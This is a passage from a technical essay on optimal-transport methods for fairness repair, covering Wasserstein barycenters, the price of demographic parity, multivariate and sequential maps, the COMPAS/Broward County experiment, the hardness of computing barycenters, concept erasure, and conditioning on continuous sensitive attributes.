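Even where it holds, the bound is loose. With means of 0 and 4 and K = 0.1, it allows the error rate to rise by 40 percentage points if the common distribution is the barycenter, and by 57 points if it is one group's distribution. No repair can raise the lowest error rate by more than 50 points, so the 57-point bound is useless. Minimizing an upper bound also doesn't necessarily minimize the loss itself, and del Barrio and colleagues say it gives only "some guidelines" for choosing the common distribution.

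They also tried the repair on the Adult data, using five numerical features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained the models on the original records and then applied them to repaired ones, much as in the argument above. The error rate rose only from 20.6% to 20.8% for logistic regression, but from 16.8% to 20.5% for a random forest, perhaps because a forest's predictions jump at its cutoffs, so moving a record even a short distance can change its prediction.

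### The exact price of parity for predictions

For predictions of a number, such as a salary or a grade, there is an exact result instead of a bound. It applies transport to the predictions rather than the features. Let m(x, z) now be the expected value of Y for a record with features x in group z. This is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error when nobody imposes parity. Let ρ_z be the distribution of these predictions in group z, and ρ̄ the barycenter of the ρ_z. If every ρ_z has a density, then

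lowest squared error under parity = E(Y − m(X, Z))² + Σ λ_z W2(ρ_z, ρ̄)².

Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet published this in 2020 in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, as did Chzhen and colleagues in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*. Xu and Strohmer later extended it to labels with several components and to sensitive attributes with infinitely many values.

The proof is short. Let g(X, Z) be any prediction that is independent of Z.

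1. Its squared error is E(Y − m)² + E(m − g)². The cross term vanishes because, given X and Z, the label is on average equal to m.
2. Within group z, the pair (m, g) is a transport plan from ρ_z to the common distribution of g. The average of (m − g)² in that group is therefore at least the squared W2 distance between the two.
3. The weighted average of these squared distances is smallest when g has the distribution ρ̄.
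4. The rank map from ρ_z to ρ̄ attains this minimum in every group.

The result is exact because the loss is itself a squared distance, whereas in the classification argument distance only stood in for the loss.

Suppose two equally large groups have predictions with the same shape and means of 50 and 60. The barycenter has mean 55, so using it to achieve parity shifts every prediction by 5 and adds 25 to the mean squared error. If the error was 100 before, a typical miss of 10 points, it becomes 125, a typical miss of about 11. Giving everyone the higher group's distribution would instead add 50, by the formula for other targets.

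Group sizes matter, as they did for features. If the group with mean 50 makes up only 10% of the population, parity raises the mean squared error by 9 overall, but by 81 in that group and only 1 in the other.

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* gives a salary example in which the two groups make up 40% and 60% of the population. Suppose a candidate from the smaller group has a predicted market salary of $40,000, and a candidate of the same rank in the larger group has one of $50,000. Both would get 0.4 × 40,000 + 0.6 × 50,000 = $46,000. An employer who hires one of each pays $2,000 more in total than at the market salaries. An employer who hires from the groups in proportion to their size pays the same total, because the barycenter keeps the overall mean. If the market salaries are discriminatory, part of the added "error" comes from removing that discrimination and is not a real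 loss.

*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) measures a model's unfairness with the same quantity, the average squared distance to the barycenter. For a linear model with normally distributed features, it equals the variance of the groups' mean predictions plus the variance of the groups' standard deviations. If the two equal groups above had standard deviations of 10 and 14, the total would be 25 + 4 = 29.

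They split the variance of the means further into a part from using Z directly, a part from the other features, and an interaction between them, which can be negative. Suppose the other features alone put one group's mean 10 points higher, and the model's coefficient for Z cancels that difference. With equal groups, the parts are 25, 25 and −50, so the difference in means contributes nothing to the measure. Dropping Z from the model without changing the other coefficients would raise the measure by 25.

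The theorem does not give how much parity raises the error rate of yes-or-no decisions. Le Gouic and colleagues point out that the squared error of a rule that outputs 0 or 1 is its error rate, but the benchmark E(Y − m)² is not the lowest possible error rate. If everyone has a 90% chance of Y = 1, the benchmark is 0.09, while the best yes-or-no rule is wrong 10% of the time. They suggest applying the result to the scores a classifier computes before it uses a cutoff.

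### Does the least movement keep the most information?

The best fair prediction uses the original features and Z. Someone who receives only repaired features has neither. Can that person do equally well?

With one continuous feature, the answer is yes if the expected label increases with the feature in every group. A person's rank by the feature is then also their rank by the prediction m. Suppose an analyst fits the expected label given X̃, by ordinary regression on the original labels. Since X̃ is independent of Z, the result for people at rank u is

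Σ λ_z m(q_z(u), z).

Each term contains the prediction at rank u in group z, so the sum is the value at rank u of the barycenter of the predictions. This is the best fair prediction, and the analyst obtains it without seeing Z. The result holds for any continuous common distribution, not just the barycenter, because only the ranks matter.

The argument breaks down if the feature points in opposite directions in different groups. Let X follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let Z be an independent fair coin with values 0 and 1, and let

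Y = (1 − 2Z) X.

Y is X in one group and −X in the other. X is already independent of Z, so both groups have the same distribution of X, which is also the barycenter, and the optimal maps leave every record unchanged. But X alone is useless for predicting Y. For any value x, the label is equally likely to be x or −x, so the best prediction is always 0, and its mean squared error is 1, which equals the variance of Y.

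Reflecting the records with Z = 1, which sends x to −x, gives the new feature X̃ = (1 − 2Z) X. It has the same bell curve in both groups, so it too is independent of Z, and it equals Y. The error falls from 1 to 0, but the average squared move rises from 0 to 2.

Both repairs produce the same common distribution and differ only in their maps, so choosing the barycenter as the target does not determine how much information survives, even when every group has a density and the barycenter is unique. The loss also doesn't depend on perfect symmetry. If Y is X in one group and −X/2 in the other, the best prediction from X alone has an error of 0.5625. Reflecting the second group before predicting reduces the error to 0.0625, the lowest value that parity allows. Such a reversal could occur if, for example, the two groups received versions of a questionnaire that number the answers in opposite orders.

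The example contradicts a lemma of Xu and Strohmer. They state that if every conditional law has a density and finite mean squared length, the barycenter version of the data carries the most information of all versions independent of Z, in the sense that every other such version built from X and Z is a function of the barycenter version alone. In the example, the barycenter version is X, but the version (1 − 2Z) X is not a function of X.

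Xu and Strohmer's proof starts correctly. The optimal maps are invertible, so the barycenter version and Z together determine the original features. Any event about another version X̃ therefore corresponds to a set of pairs (x, z), where x is a value of the barycenter version and z is a value of Z. They then conclude from independence that this set must consist of certain values of x combined with every value of z. This does not follow, because independence restricts the probabilities of events but not the shapes of these sets. In the example, the event X̃ > 0 corresponds to the pairs with x > 0 and z = 0, together with the pairs with x < 0 and z = 1.

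The error affects their description of the best fair data set, which relies on this lemma. They also allow the analyst to transform the training labels, but that doesn't fix the barycenter version here. A model's prediction is a function of X whatever labels it trains on, and every function of X has a mean squared error of at least 1 in predicting Y. Their theorem on how much parity increases prediction error doesn't use the lemma and still holds.

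In practice, the loss may often be small. Xu and Strohmer tested a simplified version of their method, which transforms both the features and the training labels by matching only means and covariances. They compared it with the procedure from *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, which corrects the predictions afterwards. The tasks were to predict the grades of about 20,000 law students and the crime rates of 1,994 US communities, with race as the sensitive attribute. The two methods performed about equally well, and each was slightly ahead in some tests. If there had been strong reversals between groups, the repaired features would probably have done clearly worse.

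An analyst who has labels can check for reversals by fitting the relation between each feature and Y separately in each group. The analyst can then reflect a reversed feature in one group before computing the maps, and independence still holds because the maps send every group to the same distribution. An agency that repairs data for unknown later uses can't run this check, and a reflection that helps predict one label may make another much harder to predict.

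## Maps for several features at once

Repairing each column separately can leave the data as revealing as before. Suppose two equally large groups have two features, and each feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The features have a correlation of +0.8 in group A and −0.8 in group B. Each column already has the same distribution in both groups, so the rank map changes nothing. But the two values usually have the same sign in A and opposite signs in B. Someone who guesses A whenever the product x₁x₂ is positive, and B otherwise, is right 79.5% of the time, because

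P(x₁x₂ > 0 | A) = ½ + arcsin(0.8)/π = 0.795.

No other guesser does better, since the ratio of the two groups' densities depends only on x₁x₂.

Column-wise repair works if the ranks of the features depend on each other in the same way in every group. Each repaired value depends only on the original value's rank within its group, so the repaired records then have the same joint distribution in every group. In that case the column-wise maps to the one-dimensional barycenters also solve the joint problem, because no joint repair can move the records less than the sum of the smallest movements needed to repair each column.

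Johndrow and Lum simulated a case where this condition fails. They drew 10,000 records with a binary Z, a bell-shaped feature and a count. Each additional unit of the bell-shaped feature raised the expected count by about 11% when Z = 0 and by about 82% when Z = 1. After column-wise repair, a linear regression still produced a much longer tail of high predictions for the group with Z = 1. Joint repair made the two distributions of predictions nearly equal. One advantage of column-wise repair, according to Johndrow and Lum, is that each column keeps a simple meaning, such as a race-adjusted number of prior arrests.

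### Brenier maps to the barycenter

In group A, the records have variance 1.8 along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and 0.2 along the other diagonal. In group B, these variances are swapped. We can turn A's distribution into B's by shrinking it by a factor of 3 along x₁ = x₂ and stretching it by a factor of 3 along the other diagonal. This map is the gradient of a convex function, so it is optimal by Brenier's theorem.

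With two equal groups, matched records meet halfway. A record in A therefore keeps (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3 of its coordinate along the long axis, and its coordinate along the short axis grows by a factor of (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The same factors apply in B along its own axes. The variances become

1.8 × (2/3)² = 0.8 and 0.2 × 2² = 0.8,

so both groups end up with the same round cloud, with covariance 0.8 times the identity matrix. The average squared move is 0.4.

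In terms of the original features, the two maps are

A: (x₁, x₂) → (4x₁ − 2x₂, 4x₂ − 2x₁)/3

B: (x₁, x₂) → (4x₁ + 2x₂, 4x₂ + 2x₁)/3.

A person in A with the values (1, 0.5) moves to (1, 0), while a person in B with the same values moves to (1.67, 1.33). The results differ because people with x₁ = 1 have an average x₂ of 0.8 in A and −0.8 in B. An x₂ of 0.5 is therefore ordinary in A but unusual in B, so the repaired record from B lies far from the center.

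With more than two groups there is no pair to meet halfway. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015), in *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space*, find the barycenter by repeated averaging:

1. Start with any distribution that has a density, as a first guess.
2. Compute the optimal map S_z from the guess to each conditional law μ_z.
3. Move every point x of the guess to the weighted average x̄ = Σ λ_z S_z(x).
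4. Repeat from step 2 until the points stop moving.

The repair map T_z is then the inverse of S_z. To see why the steps help, split the squared deviations at each point:

Σ λ_z ‖x − S_z(x)‖² = ‖x − x̄‖² + Σ λ_z ‖x̄ − S_z(x)‖².

The average of the left side over the guess is the guess's transport cost. The average of the last term is at least the new guess's cost, because pairing x̄ with S_z(x) is one way of moving the new guess onto group z. Each round therefore lowers the cost by at least the average squared length of the step. No distribution has a lower cost than a barycenter, so the procedure must leave a barycenter with a density unchanged. If the procedure leaves only one distribution unchanged, that distribution is the barycenter.

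Step 2 takes the most computation because it requires solving a full transport problem for every group in every round. When the groups' distributions are bell curves, a formula replaces this calculation.

### Affine maps

Let m_z and C_z be the mean and the covariance matrix of the features in group z, and let S be the covariance matrix of the common law. For a positive definite matrix M, M^½ is the positive definite matrix whose square is M. If the groups have multivariate bell curves, the optimal map is affine (a matrix multiplication plus a shift):

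T_z(x) = m + A_z (x − m_z), where m = Σ λ_z m_z and

A_z = C_z^(−½) (C_z^½ S C_z^½)^½ C_z^(−½).

Multiplying out shows that A_z C_z A_z = S, so every group gets the covariance S. Many other matrices would do that too, since a suitable rotation can come between undoing the old covariance and imposing the new one. But A_z is the only one that is symmetric and positive definite, which makes the map the gradient of a convex function. With a single feature, A_z is just the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old. (The theorem in Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues prints the map as m − m_z + A_z x, which generally gives the wrong mean unless the analyst centers the data first.)

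The barycenter's covariance is the unique positive definite solution of

S = Σ λ_z (S^½ C_z S^½)^½.

S appears on both sides, so in general one has to iterate. Applied to bell curves, the averaging procedure becomes

new S = S^(−½) [ Σ λ_z (S^½ C_z S^½)^½ ]² S^(−½),

and Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues proved that it converges to the barycenter. Xu and Strohmer use a simpler version that sets the new S equal to the right side of the equation. *Fixed-point iterations for several dissimilarity measure barycenters in the Gaussian case* (2022) mentions no convergence proof for the simple version, but reports good convergence in extensive tests. In the example with correlations of ±0.8, starting from the identity matrix, the averaging procedure reaches 0.8 in one step. The simple version goes through 0.894, 0.846, 0.823 and 0.811. For two groups there is also a closed form, which comes from letting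 matched records meet part of the way, as above.

Affine maps need very little from the data. With five features, each group contributes five means and fifteen variances and covariances.

### When affine maps are exact

The formulas hold less broadly than Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues claim. They say that the formulas work not just for bell curves but for any location-scatter family, which contains every distribution one can make by shifting a base shape and multiplying it by a positive definite matrix. Xu and Strohmer repeat the claim.

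Suppose the base distribution is uniform on the square with corners (±1, ±1). Doubling the square's width gives a rectangle with corners (±2, ±1), and stretching the square by 2 along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ gives a rhombus with corners ±(2, 2) and ±(1, −1). Both shapes belong to the family. An affine map from the rectangle onto the rhombus must send corners to corners, but none of the possible assignments comes from a symmetric matrix, so the optimal map between the two is not affine. The claim that optimal maps within the family are affine does hold if the base shape looks the same from every direction, as a round bell curve does, or if all the stretchings use the same axes.

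Outside these cases, the affine maps equalize only the means and covariances. Xu and Strohmer call the result a pseudo-barycenter. They prove that when the maps are applied to predictions, the result has the smallest squared error among all predictions whose mean and covariance don't depend on Z.

The affine maps can leave the data far from independent of the sensitive attribute. Suppose one feature has an exponential distribution with mean 1 in one group and a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in the other. The means and variances already match, so the affine maps leave every record unchanged. But 16% of the normal group is below zero, and none of the exponential group is. The total variation distance is 0.32, so the best method of guessing a record's group from this feature is wrong only 34% of the time. A lender who approves everyone above 3 would approve 5.0% of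 the exponential group and 2.3% of the normal group, a ratio of 0.46. The rank map would remove the whole difference between the groups.

Xu and Strohmer defend the weaker requirement by arguing that noise in the data makes higher moments hard to equalize, and that many methods, such as principal component analysis and K-means clustering, use only means and covariances anyway. Principal component analysis does, but K-means depends on the whole distribution. With two clusters, K-means would split the example at about 1.27 and put 28% of the exponential group in the upper cluster, compared with 39% of the other group.

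They compare the pseudo-barycenter to linear regression, which people use because it is simple and robust, even when a more flexible model would fit better. The comparison seems fair for someone who wants to reduce disparities, but it is less convincing for an agency that wants to promise every later user that the data is independent of Z.

### Adjusting the features in sequence

Johndrow and Lum achieve joint independence with one-dimensional maps only. They put the features in some order and then

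1. replace x₁ by the value with the same rank in the common distribution, where the rank is among people with the same Z,
2. do the same for x₂, with the rank among people who have the same Z and the same repaired x̃₁, and
3. continue in this way, ranking each feature among people with the same Z and the same repaired values so far.

The rank in step 2 is uniform whatever the values of Z and x̃₁, so x̃₂ is independent of both. The same holds at every later step, and the joint distribution of the repaired features given Z is the product

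P(x̃₁) P(x̃₂) ⋯ P(x̃_d),

which does not contain Z. For counts and categories, the rank is a random draw from an interval, as with a single feature.

The product also implies that the repaired features are independent of each other, which parity doesn't require. If income and savings rise together in every group, the chain removes that relation too. To avoid this, one could use the conditional quantiles of a common law with dependent features at each step, but one would have to choose that law.

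In the example with correlations of ±0.8, suppose we start with x₁. It stays as it is, and in group A the second feature becomes

x̃₂ = (x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.6.

In B the minus sign becomes a plus. The matrix of this map isn't symmetric, so by Brenier's theorem it can't be the map with the least movement. Starting with x₂ gives a different repair. The table compares both orders with the barycenter maps. Its last two columns give the mean squared error of the best prediction from the repaired features, first when the label equals x₁ + x₂ and then when it equals x₁.

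| Repair | New values of (1, 0.5) in A | Average squared move | Error for x₁ + x₂ | Error for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barycenter maps | (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chain, x₁ first | (1, −0.5) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Chain, x₂ first | (1, 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the sum, the barycenter maps reach the smallest error that parity allows. For x₁ alone, the chain that starts with x₁ is better, because x₁ has the same distribution in both groups and doesn't need to change. The order of the chain therefore affects the error, and an analyst who knows which feature matters most for the label can put it first to preserve it. Johndrow and Lum call the order arbitrary and choose it for convenience, which is reasonable for an agency that doesn't know how others will use the data.

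### The Broward County experiment

Johndrow and Lum tried the chain on the Broward County records, which were at the center of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting re-arrest. ProPublica had found that among defendants who were not re-arrested, COMPAS misclassified 45% of African Americans and 24% of Caucasians as future reoffenders. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. When re-arrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool generally can't equalize both the rate of false alarms and the chance that a high-scoring defendant is re-arrested. Johndrow and Lum rejected both criteria because they treat re-arrest as a fair measure of re-offending.

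They began the chain with the features that had the most complicated distributions, so that those models would have the fewest inputs:

1. For age, they used the observed ranks within each race.
2. For prior offenses and the "other" juvenile charges, they fitted negative binomial regressions with an extra allowance for zeros.
3. For juvenile felonies and then misdemeanors, they fitted Poisson regressions with the same allowance.
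4. For sex, they fitted a logistic regression.

Each regression used race and the features already repaired. The regressions included repaired age and repaired prior offenses both as numbers and in bins, to capture nonlinear relations.

The chain gives exact independence only if these models are right, and errors in them leave some dependence on race in the data. Johndrow and Lum advise against automating this step. They checked that the estimated ranks were roughly uniform for each race. They also computed Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, for every pair of variables, and for most pairs it fell to nearly zero. These checks can miss dependence that appears only when race is compared with two features together, which is the kind that column-wise repair leaves behind. A classifier trained to predict race from all six repaired features would have been a harder test.

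Logistic regression on the repaired data equalized the predicted risks about as well as the random forest did. After the repair, the forest's area under the curve was 0.71, close to the 0.70 reported for COMPAS, which also uses a battery of psychological questions. With a cutoff at 50% risk, the forest's results by race were as follows.

| Measure | Repair | African American | Caucasian | Hispanic |
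|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | Before | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| | After | 67% | 68% | 70% |
| Re-arrested, among those flagged | Before | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| | After | 75% | 63% | 65% |
| Not re-arrested, among those not flagged | Before | 64% | 68% | 68% |
| | After | 63% | 71% | 72% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the same prediction now corresponded to different re-arrest rates for the two groups. Among defendants the model did not flag, 37% of African Americans were re-arrested, compared with 29% of Caucasians. If re-arrests accurately reflect re-offending, this gap is miscalibration, but skewed policing could also produce it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because nobody observed the actual re-offenses.

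### How hard is it to compute a barycenter?

Finding the optimal plan between two samples is a linear program solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the data. Barycenters are harder to compute. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2021), in *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute*, prove that no algorithm can compute the barycenter's objective value in time polynomial in the number of groups, records and features unless P = NP. Few computer scientists expect P = NP, because it would mean that a large class of problems thought to be hard has fast solutions.

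The proof uses the fact that every point of a barycenter is the average of one record from each group, so a solver has to find combinations of records, one per group, that lie close together. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà build k groups from a network. They give each group a copy of every member and place connected members close together. A sufficiently tight combination then exists only if the network contains k members who are all connected to each other, and finding such a clique is a classic hard problem. The result holds even if all groups have equal weight and every feature is 0 or 1. Under a slightly stronger assumption, it also rules out fast algorithms that get arbitrarily close to the optimum. *Dimensionality Reduction for Wasserstein Barycenter* (2021) adds that if the barycenter may have only a fixed number of points, even getting within 0.13% of the lowest cost is NP-hard.

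The difficulty depends on the number of groups and features. The standard linear program has one variable for every combination of one record from each group. With 1,000 records per group, two groups require a million variables, which is manageable, but four groups, such as the combinations of two races and two sexes, require a trillion. A polynomial-time algorithm exists for a fixed number of features, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

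A repair doesn't need the exact barycenter, however, because any common distribution will do, and a slightly wrong one only adds some movement. Without a barycenter solver, one can use the distribution of whichever group makes the total transport cost smallest. For one feature or several, that cost is at most twice the barycenter's. This is because, when the groups are matched through the barycenter, the average squared distance between two independently chosen groups is twice the average squared distance to the barycenter. According to Altschuler and Boix-Adserà, a factor of 2 was also the best guarantee of any known polynomial-time algorithm in high dimensions.

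Errors in the maps are more serious, because if two groups land on slightly different distributions, some information about Z survives.

### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

Recent solvers give up guarantees for speed. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell, 2025) presents a method that starts with random points and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the total transport cost. Each step uses only a small random batch from every group, which made the method 2 to 50 times as fast as solvers that use all the records at once. *Federated Calculation of the Free-Support Transportation Barycenter by Single-Loop Dual Decomposition* (Lin and Ruszczyński, 2025) deals with data that banks or hospitals can't share. Its algorithm picks the barycenter's points from a list of candidates, exchanges only aggregated information,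 and avoids solving a transport problem in every round. The paper cites fair insurance pricing as a motivation but tests the algorithm on artificial mixtures of distributions.

*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (Montesuma, 2026) has the broadest comparison on fairness data. It introduces BaryFM, a neural network that learns a velocity for each point, so that records flow from their group to the barycenter. Once trained, BaryFM works for any group weights, so an analyst can compare equal weights with population shares without retraining. Montesuma repaired four data sets with 13 solvers, using equal weights, and trained a logistic regression on each repaired version. The table shows six of the solvers on the Adult data, where the good outcome is a high income and Z is sex, and on the Broward County data, where the good outcome is no re-arrest and Z is race.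 The ratio is the disparate impact ratio, with its spread between runs.

| Solver | Adult: accuracy | Adult: ratio | Broward: accuracy | Broward: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.8% | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 69.2% | 0.66 ± 0.01 |
| Discrete, all records at once | 78.8% | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 67.0% | 1.01 ± 0.01 |
| Gradient flow | 78.7% | 1.03 ± 0.03 | 65.9% | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| Normalizing flow | 80.5% | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 67.4% | 0.87 ± 0.04 |
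| Neural optimal transport | 79.5% | 1.07 ± 0.18 | 68.1% | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Convex networks (NWBU) | 80.9% | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 68.4% | 0.69 ± 0.05 |
| BaryFM | 79.7% | 1.01 ± 0.17 | 67.6% | 1.02 ± 0.01 |

All of these solvers are meant to achieve full repair, but their results differ widely. On the Adult data, the normalizing flow still failed the 80% rule, and the convex networks made the disparity worse. The two solvers that work directly with points, the discrete one and the gradient flow, came closest to parity overall but lost the most accuracy. Montesuma sees this as a trade-off, in which neural solvers keep more accuracy but leave some disparity. Some of that accuracy may come from information about Z that the maps failed to remove.

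BaryFM's average ratio on the Adult data is close to the ideal value of 1, but the spread of 0.17 means that a typical run could give 0.85 or 1.18. An agency releases a repaired data set from a single run, so the discrete solver looks better for this purpose. The ratio also describes only one classifier at one cutoff, and a value of 1 doesn't establish independence.

The other two data sets provide less evidence about parity between two groups. In the data on 30,000 credit card customers, the ratio between the sexes was already 0.97 before any repair, yet the gradient flow lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 77.0%. In a US survey of young people with four groups by race and sex, BaryFM raised the ratio from 0.84 to 1.00 and lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 82.4%. But this ratio is an average over three groups, so it can equal 1 without parity in each group, as with values of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

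The comparison includes neither plain affine maps nor the chain, so it doesn't show whether the neural solvers perform well enough to justify their complexity. BaryFM used about 645,000 parameters for the five features of the Adult data, while an affine repair needs 20 per group.

Montesuma also scored three of the solvers on stretched copies of a spiral, using the affine formula's result as the true barycenter. A spiral doesn't look the same from every direction, and the copies are stretched along different axes, so the formula isn't guaranteed to be right. This makes the accuracy scores on the spirals harder to interpret but doesn't affect the fairness results.

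### Removing a concept from a neural network

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, into a long list of numbers called a representation, and researchers sometimes want to remove a concept such as gender from these representations. *LEACE* (2023) does this with a single affine map that changes the representations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. The map gives every class the same mean, which is provably necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from using the representations to predict the concept. The paper uses the map to remove gender from the word representations of the language model BERT, and applies it layer by layer to larger models to measure how much they rely on parts of speech.

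Equal means are an even weaker requirement than equal means and covariances. In the example with correlations of ±0.8, all the means are already zero, so LEACE would change nothing. A classifier using the sign of x₁x₂ would still identify the group 79.5% of the time.

Unlike repair, LEACE also uses the same map for everyone, so it doesn't need to know Z for each new input. If P is the matrix of the map, equal means require P(m₁ − m₀) = 0, so the map has to remove the direction between the group means. Maps that differ by group could move the two means to the same point without removing that direction.

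Removing one concept's direction can damage other concepts whose directions overlap with it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies two concepts whose directions have unit length and inner product ρ. Removing one direction by a perpendicular projection leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, which is 19% if ρ = 0.9. A slanted projection can preserve the other direction completely, but it must stretch some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 for the same ρ.

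*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) requires the same independence as total repair. The new representation must have zero mutual information with the concept, so no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from it. Under this constraint, the paper maximizes the information the new representation keeps about the original, whereas optimal transport would minimize the squared distance between them.

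## Continuous sensitive attributes and the disintegration of measures

If the sensitive attribute is exact age or income, the "group" with a particular value may contain one person or nobody. The definition of the conditional law μ_z used so far then breaks down, because it relies on dividing one probability by another:

μ_z(A) = P(X ∈ A, Z = z) / P(Z = z).

For a continuous Z, the numerator and the denominator are both zero, so even someone who knew the joint distribution of X and Z exactly could not use the formula. Small samples cause a separate problem. Tabak, Trigila and Zhao (2019), in *Data Driven Conditional Optimal Transport*, note that a data set typically holds one record or none for each value of a continuous variable.

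The obvious fix is to condition on a narrow interval around z, which has positive probability, and then shrink it. If X and Z have a joint density p(x, z) that is regular enough, the conditional probabilities converge, and the limiting law has the density

p(x, z) / ∫ p(x′, z) dx′.

*A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (Yan, Mills and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same ratio works when some variables are continuous and others are counts. If Z is age and X is the number of prior offenses, the integral over X becomes a sum over the possible numbers of offenses.

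Some data have no joint density. Suppose a lender removes age but keeps the date of birth as a feature. All the pairs (X, Z) then lie on a line, which has zero area. Each μ_z should put all its mass on one date, but we can't compute it as a ratio of densities.

### The disintegration theorem

Disintegration defines all the conditional laws together instead of one at a time. The theorem states that there is a family of probability distributions μ_z, one for each z, such that μ_z(A) is a measurable function of z for every A and

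P(X ∈ A, Z ∈ B) = ∫_B μ_z(A) dλ(z)

for all measurable sets A and B. (A measurable function is one regular enough for its integrals and probabilities to make sense.) With a few groups, the integral is a sum over the groups, and the formula is the ordinary law of total probability.

The conditions are mild. As Yan and colleagues set it out, Z may take values in any measurable space, while X must take values in a standard Borel space. That class includes d-dimensional space, the integers and combinations of the two, so it covers any table of numbers and categories. Chang and Pollard (1997), in *Conditioning as disintegration*, recommend working with conditional distributions in this form, and Xu and Strohmer use it to define the conditional laws in their theory of repair. (Their formula prints the integral over the feature space, but it should run over the values of Z.)

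The family is unique except on a set of z with probability zero. To see why, let μ_z and μ′_z both satisfy the formula.

1. Fix a set A, and let B be the set of z for which μ_z(A) > μ′_z(A). Both families give the same integral over B, so λ(B) = 0. The same holds with the inequality reversed.
2. Repeat this for every box A whose corners have rational coordinates. There are only countably many such boxes, so the exceptional values of z still have total probability zero.
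3. For every other z, the two laws agree on all these boxes, and therefore on all measurable sets.

Step 2 uses the condition on X, which guarantees a countable collection of sets that determines the whole law. Each set A has its own exceptional values of z, and without such a collection, the exceptions for all the sets together could include every value of z.

Yan and colleagues show that the remaining freedom is harmless by replacing the conditional law at the single value 42 with an arbitrary one. Two analysts who disagreed only about the law at that value would agree on every probability and would never see an observation on which their answers differ.

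### Independence for almost every z

The repaired features X̃ = T(X, Z) have a conditional law ν_z given Z = z. Xu and Strohmer use, without proof, the fact that X̃ is independent of Z exactly when ν_z is the same distribution for λ-almost every z (all z outside a set of probability zero). Both directions follow from disintegration.

Suppose first that ν_z = ν for almost every z. Then

P(X̃ ∈ A, Z ∈ B) = ∫_B ν_z(A) dλ(z) = ν(A) λ(B).

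If B contains every value of Z, then P(X̃ ∈ A) = ν(A). The joint probability is therefore P(X̃ ∈ A) P(Z ∈ B) for any A and B, so X̃ and Z are independent by definition.

Now suppose that X̃ is independent of Z, and let ν be the law of X̃. Then

P(X̃ ∈ A, Z ∈ B) = ν(A) λ(B) = ∫_B ν(A) dλ(z).

So the constant family, with the law ν at every z, satisfies the disintegration formula. The family ν_z satisfies it too, so by uniqueness ν_z = ν for almost every z.

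Independence guarantees that the repaired features have the same distribution for every set of values of Z with positive probability. People aged 40 to 41 have the same distribution of repaired features as everyone else, and so do people born on a Tuesday if Z is the exact time of birth. The guarantee doesn't cover any single value of Z, which has probability zero. A repair could leave the features of people aged exactly 42 unchanged, and X̃ would still be independent of Z.

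The exceptions can include every value a computer can store, because those values all have finitely many digits and so form a countable set, which has probability zero under any continuous λ. A program could therefore skip the repair for every record in the table without contradicting the theorem.

If the repaired law ν_z changes continuously with z and equals ν for almost every z, it equals ν at every z in the range of the data. If it differed from ν at one such z, it would also differ throughout an interval around that z, and this interval would have positive probability. A repair with smoothly varying maps therefore does more than the theorem requires. Estimating the maps also requires some smoothness in z, because the estimate at each value has to use data from people with nearby values.

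Many continuous attributes take some values with positive probability, such as an income of exactly zero, and the repaired law must be correct at each such value. The same applies to every recorded age if the data give age in whole years. If the population changes, maps that work for almost every age among people aged 18 to 65 are not guaranteed to work for a 70-year-old, because ages above 65 had probability zero in the original population.

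### Why Z has to be a variable

The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox shows that the distribution of the features given an isolated event of probability zero is not unique.

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. What is the distribution of X₁ given that X₁ = X₂? Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, compare two ways to find out. If we condition on the difference X₁ − X₂ and set it to 0, the density of X₁ is

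e^(−x²) / √π,

which is highest at x = 0. If we condition on the ratio X₁/X₂ and set it to 1, the density is

|x| e^(−x²),

which is zero at x = 0. The event is the same in both cases, apart from the single point where both variables are zero.

The answers differ because the narrow intervals correspond to regions of different shapes in the plane. The pairs whose difference is close to 0 form a band of constant width around the line x₁ = x₂. Those whose ratio is close to 1 form a wedge whose width is proportional to |x|, which produces the extra factor |x|. *The lion in the attic* (Bungert and Wacker, 2020) works through a similar pair of calculations and shows that other choices of variable can produce almost any distribution.

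The original paradox concerns a point chosen uniformly on a globe and then found to lie on a particular meridian, taken as a full circle through both poles. If we condition on longitude, the neighboring slices taper toward the poles, and the probability that the point is within 30° of the equator is 1/2. If we condition on distance from the circle, the neighboring strips have constant width, and the probability is 1/3. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov's explanation was that the circle has a distribution only as one member of a partition of the sphere into such circles.

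Repair therefore requires specifying the variable Z. An analyst who removes the difference between two scores and one who removes their ratio will use different conditional laws for people whose scores are equal, and each family of laws is correct for its own variable.

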